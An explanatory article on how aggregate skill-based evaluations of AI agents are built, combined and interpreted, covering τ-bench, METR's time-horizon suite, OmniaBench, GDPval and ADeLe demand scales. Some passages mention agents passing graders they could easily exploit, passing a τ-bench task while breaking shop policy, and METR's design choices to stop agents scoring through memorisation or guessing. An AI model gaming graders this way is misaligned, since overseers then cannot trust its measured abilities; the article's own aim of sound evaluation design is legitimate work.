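# Aggregate skill-based evaluation of AI agents: building, combining and interpreting scores from many task suites

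## What an aggregate evaluation of agents is, and deciding what it is for

An aggregate skill-based evaluation measures what an AI agent can do across many kinds of work. An agent is a language model with software that lets it act in an environment over many steps, such as searching a database, editing files or rebooking a flight. Evaluators give the agent many tasks, group them by skill, such as coding or web research, and combine the results into one or a few numbers. Developers quote these numbers when they launch a product, researchers plot them against time, and people who worry about dangerous capabilities check them for warning signs.

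Evaluators use many tasks because success on one is weak evidence of success on another. The OECD's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* gives the example of chess and Go, two games that look similar. Computers became superhuman at chess in the late 1990s but took about twenty more years to match people at Go, and the program that did so worked in a completely different way. Using many tasks, however, requires someone to decide which ones to include and how much each one counts.

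### One task, from instructions to grade

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent works for an online shop or an airline. In one task, a second language model plays a shopper called Mei Davis, following a script that the agent cannot see. The script describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts.

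The agent starts with the shop's policy and a set of tools, functions it can call to look up or change records. The policy permits one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei Davis cannot have both. The agent has to find her order, work out how much each option would save, tell her, get her confirmation and register the return. When the model playing the customer ends the conversation, a program grades the outcome with two checks. It compares the shop's database with the only correct final state, in which the bottle is due for return, the refund goes to her credit card and nothing else has changed. It also searches the agent's messages for 54.04 and 41.64, the savings from the return and the exchange. Each check yields 0 or 1 and the grade is their product, so the agent passes only if both succeed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's policy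 by registering the return without asking for confirmation.

Mei Davis's request, with its instructions, database, tools and grading rule, is a task. A run is one attempt at a task by one agent. Runs of the same task can end differently because the agent and the simulated customer word their messages differently each time. The 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks form a task suite, or benchmark.

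The software around the model is called the scaffold, or in many papers the "harness". It supplies the tools, manages memory and runs the loop in which the model picks an action, receives the result and picks again. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same 87 tasks in two scaffolds, with the same written guidance available in both. The model passed 60.8% in Gemini CLI and 52.8% in OpenHands. A score therefore describes a model and a scaffold together, even when a headline mentions only the model.

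An aggregate score is a single number computed from results on many tasks or suites. Even the simplest one requires choosing how to weight those results, and the results alone don't determine which weighting is right. In the original τ-bench experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its mean over all 165 tasks, called the micro-average, is 53%. Its macro-average, which counts the two domains equally, is 48%.

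### Two meanings of "skill"

In its older meaning, a skill is a competence. The OECD chapter gives programming in Python, solving differential equations and working in teams as examples. It distinguishes skills from abilities, which are the underlying capacities, such as verbal or spatial ones, that allow someone to acquire skills. An evaluator who puts forty programming tasks under the heading "coding" is using "skill" in this older sense. The forty tasks form a skill group, a set of tasks that the evaluator treats as measuring the same competence.

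Since Anthropic introduced "Agent Skills" in October 2025, the word "skill" has meant not only an ability but also a package of files that somebody gives to an agent. The package contains written instructions for a class of tasks and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill more broadly, as a reusable module with four parts: a condition for when it applies, a procedure to follow, a rule for when to stop, and an interface through which an agent or another program can call it.

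Despite its name, SkillsBench measures how much the manuals help agents. Li and colleagues ran each of their 87 tasks with and without expert-written files, on 18 combinations of model and scaffold, and the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5% with the files. When they had agents write their own files first, on three of those combinations, the agents scored 8 to 12 percentage points lower than with no files. The files can therefore raise or lower measured competence, which is a good reason to keep the two meanings of "skill" apart. From here on, "skill" means a competence, and the packages are called "instruction files".

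### The theoretical ideal and its weights

The most general answer to the questions of which tasks to include and how to weight them comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They took intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, described as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. μ is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the coins, and earns a dollar if it guessed correctly. Mei Davis's shop is also an environment in this sense, with the grade as the reward. V is the total reward that agent π can expect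 in environment μ. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The score Υ (upsilon) is the weighted sum of the agent's expected total rewards across all environments in E.

The weight is 2 to the power of minus K(μ), where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable because E is infinite and an infinite set has no uniform distribution. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue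 the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58 next.

The formula gives sensible scores in some easy cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it earns a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment, which has a tiny weight, and almost none elsewhere. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because that requires finding the shortest program that describes each environment. To find it, one would have to know what every shorter program produces, but some of those programs never stop running, and no general procedure can identify which.

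Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, approximated the measure by generating random programs in a language with only a few symbols, treating each program as an environment, and discarding those that ran for too long. They then took the plain average of the agent's rewards. The average needs no explicit weights, because each additional bit of program length already halves the chance that a given program is sampled.

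A deeper objection is that the weights depend on the reference machine, the computer on which the programs run, and there is no canonical choice of machine. A description that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Changing the machine alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but because K is in an exponent, a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling the language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments built from logical rules.

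Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an admissible set of weights can give 99.9% of the total to a single environment, one where the first action brings either the maximum reward forever or nothing forever. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move. In a related construction, the environment behaves normally until the agent departs from a chosen policy, then gives no reward ever again. This construction can bring any computable policy, even one of doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind these examples as unnatural, but report that attempts to define a natural one have failed.

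Other critics object to the preference for simplicity itself. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the definition. Even a formula covering every computable environment does not produce neutral weights, so someone building a practical test has to choose the weights and needs a reason for the choice.

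### From Atari games to agent suites

Practical evaluation began with existing collections. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, gave programs access to games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. They wanted test domains that were varied, interesting in their own right, and made by outsiders, so that researchers could not shape the tests to suit their methods. They tuned their agents on five games and tested them on fifty others drawn at random from a list. The results were hard to combine from the start. One of their learning agents scored 6,459 points in *H.E.R.O.* and 16 in *Boxing*, and the average of those two scores has no useful meaning.

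Researchers later rescaled each game's score against a human player's, which made it possible to average across games, but the average was still uninformative. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier agents that beat the human benchmark on 51 or 52 of 57 games, sometimes by a factor of more than ten, but often learned nothing on the rest. The agent it introduces was the first to beat the benchmark on all 57, which its designers achieved by working on the games that a high average had let researchers overlook.

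Researchers built broad suites of written problems to test language models. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2023) introduced BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. In most of them, the model read a text and produced an answer. Suites for agents followed from 2023 on. AgentBench tested models in several interactive environments, WebArena in working replicas of websites, and SWE-bench on real problems that programmers had reported in public software projects.

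The later history of τ-bench shows how quickly such suites age. Victor Barres, one of the researchers behind it, dates the second version to June 2025 and the third to March 2026. Sierra, which created the suite, announced new banking tasks, voice tests and corrections to older tasks in *τ³-Bench*. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026), a packaged copy of the suite, has 375 tasks in four domains. The corrections were overdue because 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults in their grading or specification, according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*. The older domains had also become too easy. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of those tasks, but the best result on the banking tasks was 25.5% at their release, and some months later it was 37.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

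### What the score is for

People want an aggregate score for at least four reasons: to rank products, to track progress over the years, to support a decision about safety, or to find an agent's weaknesses. The 87 tasks of SkillsBench show how much the reason matters. Li and colleagues report these pass rates by domain, averaged over all 18 combinations of model and scaffold:

| Domain | Tasks | Without instruction files | With instruction files |
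|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% |
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Media production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% |

With every task counting equally, the overall figure without instruction files is 33.9%. An accounting firm choosing an agent has little use for natural science and might give half the weight to finance and half to office work, which lowers the figure to 29.8%. If the firm plans to write instruction files for its own procedures, the last column is the relevant one, and the figure is about 43%. General rankings such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of results on several suites, cannot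 fit every buyer because their publishers must pick one set of weights for all readers.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent would be dangerous in the hands of a criminal hacker. Only 7 of the 87 tasks test cybersecurity. An agent that went from failing all seven to passing all seven would gain only 8 points overall, and a small decline elsewhere could cancel the gain. For this purpose, the evaluators should report cybersecurity separately, add much harder tasks to it, and give the agent every aid that a capable attacker would have. METR, which tests models for dangerous autonomous capabilities, assembled a suite with tasks that take experienced people up to a week. It concedes that the tasks are only loosely connected to particular threats and measure something closer to general professional ability in engineering and research. It also warns that evaluators can underestimate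 a model by missing an obstacle that a little more work would remove, or overestimate it by excusing a real failure as a technical glitch.

To track progress, evaluators need to keep the tasks and weights the same from year to year, or have a way to link the old set to the new one. Some tasks must also be hard enough that future agents have room to improve. One response is to report a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that an agent can complete with a given probability.

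The overall figure is nearly useless for finding weaknesses. The table is more helpful because it points to finance, and the records of individual runs are better still. Sierra read thousands of these records and found that weak agents on the banking tasks tended to search the company's documents once at the start, while strong ones searched again whenever the customer said something new.

### The steps of the work

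Deciding on the purpose comes first because each later choice depends on it. The remaining steps follow roughly in this order, though evaluators often have to go back, for example when they find a faulty task during a run.

1. Choose existing tasks or build new ones that suit the purpose.
2. Group the tasks into skills, either by a scheme set in advance or, once there are results, by looking at which tasks agents tend to pass or fail together.
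3. Run the agents under stated conditions and check that recorded successes are real.
4. Combine the results, with a weighted average, with a statistical model that infers an underlying ability, or on a scale of human working time.
5. State how uncertain the score is and how consistently the agent performs.
6. Test whether the score predicts performance on other work, and judge how much it says about general capability.

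## Choosing and building the tasks

Every collection of tasks represents a larger body of work, which statisticians call the population. The builders have to say what that work is before anyone can judge how well the tasks represent it. METR's suite was meant to represent the skills needed for research and software engineering (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). *OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is meant to represent a much wider range of work, covering the things that consumers, businesses and employees do with software.

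No complete list exists of the work a task suite is meant to represent, so its builders can't sample tasks from one at random. Instead, they collect or write tasks that meet a set of criteria. METR used to pay outsiders for tasks, and its guide for them, *Desiderata*, lists five domains: software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning, general tasks such as research for a phishing attack, and work that makes an existing model more capable.

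METR wanted the tasks' difficulty spread evenly. If most tasks were either very easy or very hard, scores would jump, level off and jump again even while agents improved steadily. It also wanted the tasks to have different obstacles, because if every task required logging in to a website, an agent that learned to log in would suddenly pass many of them. For a similar reason, it advised task writers to split long tasks. An agent that can do 95 of a task's 100 parts but gets stuck on an early one may score no higher than an agent that can do none.

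### Writing a task and its grader

Programs score METR's tasks between 0 and 1, and much of the guide covers how an agent could score well without having the ability being tested. An agent asked to write a Python interpreter might reproduce public code from its training data, so METR suggests an interpreter for a new and obscure language. An agent that has to answer yes or no after a forensic investigation can guess, so the answer should be a random ten-character string. A task that involves attacking ChatGPT would change whenever OpenAI updated the model, so the target should be an open model running on the same machine.

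Automatic grading also limits which work the suite can cover. METR advises against tasks like building a playable video game, because a person would have to judge the result, and prefers tasks like building a payment system that has to pass automated tests. Kwa and colleagues list other ways in which their tasks are tidier than real work. The agent never has to deal with other agents, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and the environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

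### Checking that a task can be solved

First drafts of tasks often have faults, such as a missing file that makes the task impossible or a loophole that makes it trivial. METR's *Quality Assurance* asks for a trial by a skilled person who did not write the task and knows only what the agent will know. The tester works with the same software and files as the agent, keeps a timer and logs progress about every half hour. Testers may use AI tools if they record which ones. For very long tasks, METR accepts a shortened trial in which the tester reads the instructions, explores the materials, describes an approach, perhaps works through the task with hints, and then estimates how long the whole task would take.

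People had completed every task in METR's original suite at least once, but many tasks still had faults. When METR revised the suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, together nearly a third of the total. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* says the usual reasons were confusing descriptions, errors in graders, and scoring that an agent could easily exploit to pass.

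### What METR's suite contains

The original 170 tasks came from three sources:

| Source | Tasks | Time for a skilled person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software atomic actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Write code that computes a running sum quickly on a graphics chip |

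HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, while RE-Bench covers research engineering in machine learning. Kwa and colleagues wrote the SWAA tasks to include early models such as GPT-2, which needed much shorter tasks than those in HCAST. They wrote 71 before seeing how any AI model did on them, and dropped the 5 that more than one person had failed. Most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes, so the combined suite is poor at measuring agents whose ability lies in between.

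The 97 HCAST tasks belong to 46 families of similar tasks. In one family, the agent has to make crosswords of different sizes. An agent that can make one size can probably make another, so the results are partly redundant. Kwa and colleagues therefore divide each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

In January 2026 METR added 73 HCAST tasks, bringing the total to 228 after removals. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new mix changed the results of existing models. GPT-5's time horizon at a 50% chance of success rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR also moved to new software for running the agents, but attributes most of the differences to the tasks and to chance. It thinks the new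 tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, as expected when evaluators add tasks without strict rules for choosing them.

### How long the tasks take people

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so the suite depends on human timings as much as on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years of experience. On HCAST, they worked in the same environment as the agents, had their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for success and speed.

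An HCAST task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than the ordinary mean would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they answered. On RE-Bench, people had eight hours to do as well as they could, so every task has a length of eight hours, and the pass mark is the average human score after about that time.

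These lengths have errors in both directions. They are based only on successful attempts, and people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. If one person finishes a task in six hours and four others give up, its recorded length is six hours, although a typical professional might need much longer. Kwa and colleagues expect this problem to be worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people who tried succeeded. But they note that some people gave up because the payment scheme made it profitable to move on quickly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

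The task lengths can also be overestimates, because the people METR hired did not know the projects. Kwa and colleagues gave some of these contractors real problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. A "two-hour task" in this suite is best understood as one that takes a capable newcomer two hours.

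The human times are weakest for the longest tasks. In METR's revised suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times, and the other 26 have estimates. Before the revision, 6 of the 14 long tasks had measured times, so METR more than doubled the number of long tasks without increasing the number with measured times.

Money is part of the reason. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, as Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. He also doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to take weeks away from their jobs.

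Tasks spread evenly by human time may not be spread evenly by difficulty for agents, even if the timings are perfect. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Builders who want an even spread of difficulty should therefore check agents' results as well as human times.

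### Generating tasks from a map of applications

METR's method yields a few hundred tasks in a narrow field. Shen and colleagues covered far more fields by having a language model generate the tasks. They started with 90 broad domains divided into 354 narrower ones, such as "attorney" under the legal industry and "password management" under tools. They compiled these domains from app stores, industry classifications and GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. Of the narrower domains, 101 concern consumers, 186 concern businesses, and 67 concern tasks that employees do in many industries.

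For each narrow domain, a web-browsing agent collected information about real products and workflows, and people then corrected it. A language model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, used this material to write a small simulated application in Python, with records, rules, and tools for reading and changing the records. Automated tests filtered out applications that did not run or behaved inconsistently.

Most of the tasks are conversations with a simulated user, and the generator builds them backwards from a solution. It works out which tools need the output of which others, samples a chain of calls that can run, and writes a request that the chain would satisfy. It then runs the chain in the application and repairs any calls that fail. Running the chain gives some assurance that the task has a solution. The written request may still be ambiguous, so people also reviewed the tasks.

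One of these tasks is set in a law firm's case-management system. The agent must check a personal-injury file, find a piece of evidence that the file wrongly links to itself, and add a new piece of evidence without changing the case's status. The remaining tasks are single requests that give all the details at the start, scheduling and allocation problems, and procedures with branches and loops.

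The full set has 1,431 tasks, and the published ranking uses a harder subset of 644. For each of the 354 narrow domains, the subset contains the conversation whose solution needs the longest chain of tool calls. It also has 200 single requests, 60 scheduling and allocation problems and 30 procedures. A program grades the procedures. For everything else, a language model checks the agent's work against a list of requirements, typically about ten, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them.

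Shen and colleagues tested 22 models in June and July 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 passed the most tasks (58.5%), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol (57.1%) and GLM-5.2 (56.8%), while the weakest model passed 9.2%. The top two were only nine tasks apart, and the order below them depends on the mix of tasks. GLM-5.2 did best of all the models on single requests, at 69%, but solved only 27% of the scheduling and allocation problems. If the four kinds of task counted equally, it would drop from third place to seventh.

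Just over half of Claude Opus 4.7's errors were failures of reasoning, mostly poor planning or ignored constraints, and relatively few came from malformed tool calls. This suggests that the tasks are hard for the intended reasons, but the grading is more doubtful. DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the users and judged the results, and it was also one of the 22 models in the ranking. When Shen and colleagues had five models judge the same runs, all five agreed on 86.3% of the individual requirements. Since one failed requirement fails the whole task, disagreement about the rest could change many grades.

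OmniaBench's scores also don't show how often an agent would succeed at everyday work. The benchmark takes one conversation from each domain, which gives every domain the same weight regardless of how many people use such software, and it deliberately selects hard cases by choosing the longest chain. METR's suite covers a smaller field, but its human scale of difficulty makes its scores easier to relate to work outside the benchmark.

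### When the tasks become too easy

As agents improve, they outgrow any fixed collection of tasks. A suite is saturated when the best agents score so high that it no longer separates them. Lee's example is MMLU, an exam for language models on subjects from astronomy to law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. From 2024 on, the leading models all scored between 88% and 93%, where the differences could be noise.

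Saturation looks different in METR's suite because the result is a length of time, which has no maximum. When an agent passes most of the longest tasks, too few failures remain to show where its ability ends, so the estimate becomes very uncertain. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, between 5 and 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could change the central estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

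Only weeks after the enlarged suite was released, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it nearly saturated. In May, METR began to warn on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

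Besides adding harder tasks, evaluators can drop tasks that every agent passes. These tasks cost money to run and add the same amount to every score, so dropping them leaves the ranking unchanged, though it changes the scores, sometimes by a lot.

### Comparing scores after tasks have been removed

CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) added it to version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October, the company left out the 30 questions that seven frontier models had each solved in all five attempts. The index uses the other 40, which Artificial Analysis keeps private.

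The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 72% on the 40 questions, equivalent to 28.8 correct answers. If it also solved the 30 easy ones, it would have 58.8 out of 70, or 84%. For a score *s* on the subset, written as a fraction, the corresponding score on the full set is:

$$\frac{30 + 40s}{70}$$

| Model | Reported score on 40 questions | Score on all 70 if it solved the other 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 84% |
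| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 78% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45% | 69% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gap between first and last is 27 points on the subset and about 15 on the full set. Removing the easy questions makes the models look further apart, though the same number of questions separates them.

Comparisons over time can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a model scores 80% on all 70 questions and its successor scores 72% on the 40-question subset. The successor looks worse, but the older model's 80% means 56 correct answers. If those include all 30 easy questions, the older model solved 26 of the other 40, or 65%, so the successor improved by 7 points on the subset.

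The formula is reasonable for frontier models but can be badly wrong for weaker ones. A small model might solve half of the 30 easy questions and 4 of the other 40. It would score 27% on the full set, but the formula would give 49%. Someone comparing small models should keep the easy questions, because small models have not saturated them.

The choice of models used to filter questions also matters. Removing questions that all seven frontier models always solve treats the seven alike, but removing the questions that one model solves would put that model at a disadvantage. Kwa and colleagues similarly argue that comparisons between AI and people are biased on benchmarks whose creators kept only questions that the best models of the day got wrong.

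The safest way to link two versions is to run the same agents on both. METR re-ran 14 of its 33 models on the revised suite, so it could tell that the new tasks had moved the scores. It left out the rest because, among other reasons, some were no longer available, some old models needed major changes to their scaffolds, and some were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. An evaluator who expects to revise a suite should run the new version while the old models are still available, and keep the results for each task so that anyone can recalculate scores on the tasks both versions share.

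## Grouping tasks into skills by a scheme set in advance

The same task can belong to several skill groups, depending on how an evaluator sorts it. An evaluator could sort Mei Davis's request to the online shop by field (customer service), by occupation (customer service representative), or by the mental work it requires, such as reading a policy, subtracting prices and working out what an upset customer wants. Each scheme groups the request with different tasks, so an agent's score for a skill depends partly on the scheme, even if its result on every task stays the same.

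An evaluator can apply any of these schemes before running any agents, because the labels come from the tasks rather than the agents' results.

### Fields of work

Most evaluators group tasks by field, as SkillsBench and METR's guide for task writers do. *OmniaBench* includes a comparison with 16 other agent benchmarks. Most of them divide their tasks by domain or application, but only a few also have a full scheme of abilities. GAIA2, for example, has seven capabilities.

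Tasks are easy to sort by field, and a buyer who wants help with accounts can look up the finance score. Fields are less useful for explaining a score. Correcting a typo in a configuration file and designing a database are both coding, but an agent that reliably fixes typos may be very bad at designing databases. Scores also depend on how hard the tasks in each field are. Agents did far better at natural science than at finance on SkillsBench, but the finance tasks may be harder.

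OmniaBench adds two more sets of labels. One covers eight sources of difficulty, including the user's intentions, changes in the environment and the need to verify results. The other covers ten capabilities: task understanding, information gathering, planning and decision making, state management, tool use, programming, data analysis, office and document handling, interactive collaboration, and reliability and safety. Agents need some of these capabilities, such as planning and state management, in almost any job, while "office and document handling" is closer to a field of work. A request to chart the figures in a spreadsheet could reasonably go under data analysis, office handling or tool use.

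### Occupations

Grouping tasks by occupation has an advantage over an improvised list of fields, because governments keep detailed records of what people in each occupation do and earn. An evaluator can use these records to choose tasks by a stated rule, as Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues did in *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work.

They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. They assigned every occupation to the sector that employs most of its workers, and kept the occupations that are mainly digital. They took each occupation's tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and used GPT-4o to classify each task as digital or not. An occupation counted as mainly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work.

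That percentage is weighted. O\*NET records how frequent, important and relevant each task is, and Patwardhan and colleagues divided each rating by its maximum and averaged the three to get the task's weight. Suppose a digital task scores 3.5 out of 7 for frequency, 4 out of 5 for importance and 90 out of 100 for relevance. Its weight is the mean of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, or 0.73. If the job's only other task is manual and has a weight of 0.40, the digital share is 0.73 divided by 1.13, or 65%, and the job qualifies.

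OpenAI aimed to take the five qualifying occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. This gave 44 occupations whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, based on their own past work. OpenAI published five tasks per occupation, or 220. Other members of the occupation grade each task by comparing the AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which. The headline score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

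The sampling rule therefore determines the occupations, but the tasks within them depend on what the professionals chose to submit. Reviewers rated how representative the tasks were at 4.4 out of 5 on average. The published subset covers 25 of the 35 skills in O\*NET but touches only 208 of 1,470 tasks listed there. The benchmark also leaves out manual work, proprietary software, communication between people, and work that relies heavily on unwritten knowledge. A high score for a nursing occupation would reflect paperwork rather than patient care.

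A GDPval score also does not show what share of the economy AI can handle. Occupations were selected based on wages, but each has the same number of tasks, so a plain average weights them equally regardless of what their workers earn. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduced GDPWorks, an extension with 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, and describes it as not weighted by GDP.

It is also hard to tell from a model's score in an occupation which ability produced it, since most GDPval tasks involve several O\*NET skills. In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 did best on plain text. Occupations differ in the kinds of file they produce, so one model could lead in a profession because it formats slides well rather than because it knows more about the work.

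### Mental demands

A third approach is to ask what a task requires of whoever does it. Tolan and colleagues had earlier taken tasks from worker surveys, occupational databases and AI benchmarks, and marked whether each one needed any of 14 mental capabilities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, turned such yes-or-no marks into levels. They call their set of labelled questions ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It has 18 scales:

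| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Mental abilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
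| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unusual the task is); volume (how long it takes a competent person) |

The scheme includes atypicality and volume because a question can be easy or hard for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to test. For example, a model may have memorized a famous puzzle. Ten simple additions that must all be right are harder than one, although they require no better grasp of arithmetic. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the chance of guessing wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

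Each scale has a rubric, a written guide that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above and gives three example questions for each level. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10 can answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. For the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

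The rule is meant to make a given level comparable across scales, but Zhou and colleagues have not calibrated it on real people. One of their examples, the Sally–Anne test, also fits the rule badly. In the test, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. They suggest rating the test at level 4 for modelling other minds, yet most five-year-olds pass it.

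### One question on the scales

Another of their examples is a logic puzzle. Every A is a B, and some Bs are Cs. No C is a D, but every D is an E. What follows about A and E? (Nothing does.)

A language model labels the puzzle by reading it with one rubric at a time and picking a level. Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for modelling other minds, since the puzzle doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. The model repeats this for the other 16 scales, and the list of levels is the puzzle's demand profile. In the study, GPT-4o labelled 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way, producing 289,944 labels.

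An AI model's ability profile uses the same 18 scales. To measure logical reasoning, Zhou and colleagues take the questions at each level of that scale, leaving out any that have a higher level on another scale. The puzzle is included at level 4 as long as it isn't at level 5 on any other scale. They then plot the model's success rate against the level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is, in effect, the level at which it succeeds half the time.

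DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, has a logical reasoning ability of 4.3, so it should solve the puzzle slightly more often than not. In the supplement to their paper, Zhou and colleagues give a simple formula for turning an ability *a* and a demand *d* into a probability of success:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

For the puzzle, *a* − *d* is 0.3 and *p* is 57%. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, needs only level 1 logical reasoning, so *p* is 96%. The full method calculates *p* for every scale and averages the results, giving low values extra influence because lacking one ability can be enough to make a model fail.

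Unlike an average score, an ability measured this way does not depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62% of the questions used to measure its knowledge of natural science, and its ability was 4.3. If an evaluator copied the level 5 questions 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Its ability also doesn't depend on which other models the evaluator tests, whereas factor analysis infers skills from patterns in many models' results.

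The ability estimates for the best models are less certain, because any estimate above 5 is an extrapolation. ADeLe has few questions at level 5, so Zhou and colleagues extend the curve by assuming that every model fails completely at level 20, and they give this invented point half the total weight in the fit.

### What the profiles reveal about benchmarks and models

The demand profiles show that benchmark names can be misleading. The same DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of a set of olympiad problems, 59.1% on the science questions of GPQA and 13.3% on the hard olympiad problems. All four supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The hard olympiad problems demand more reasoning than the easy ones. GPQA demands less reasoning than either set but much more scientific knowledge.

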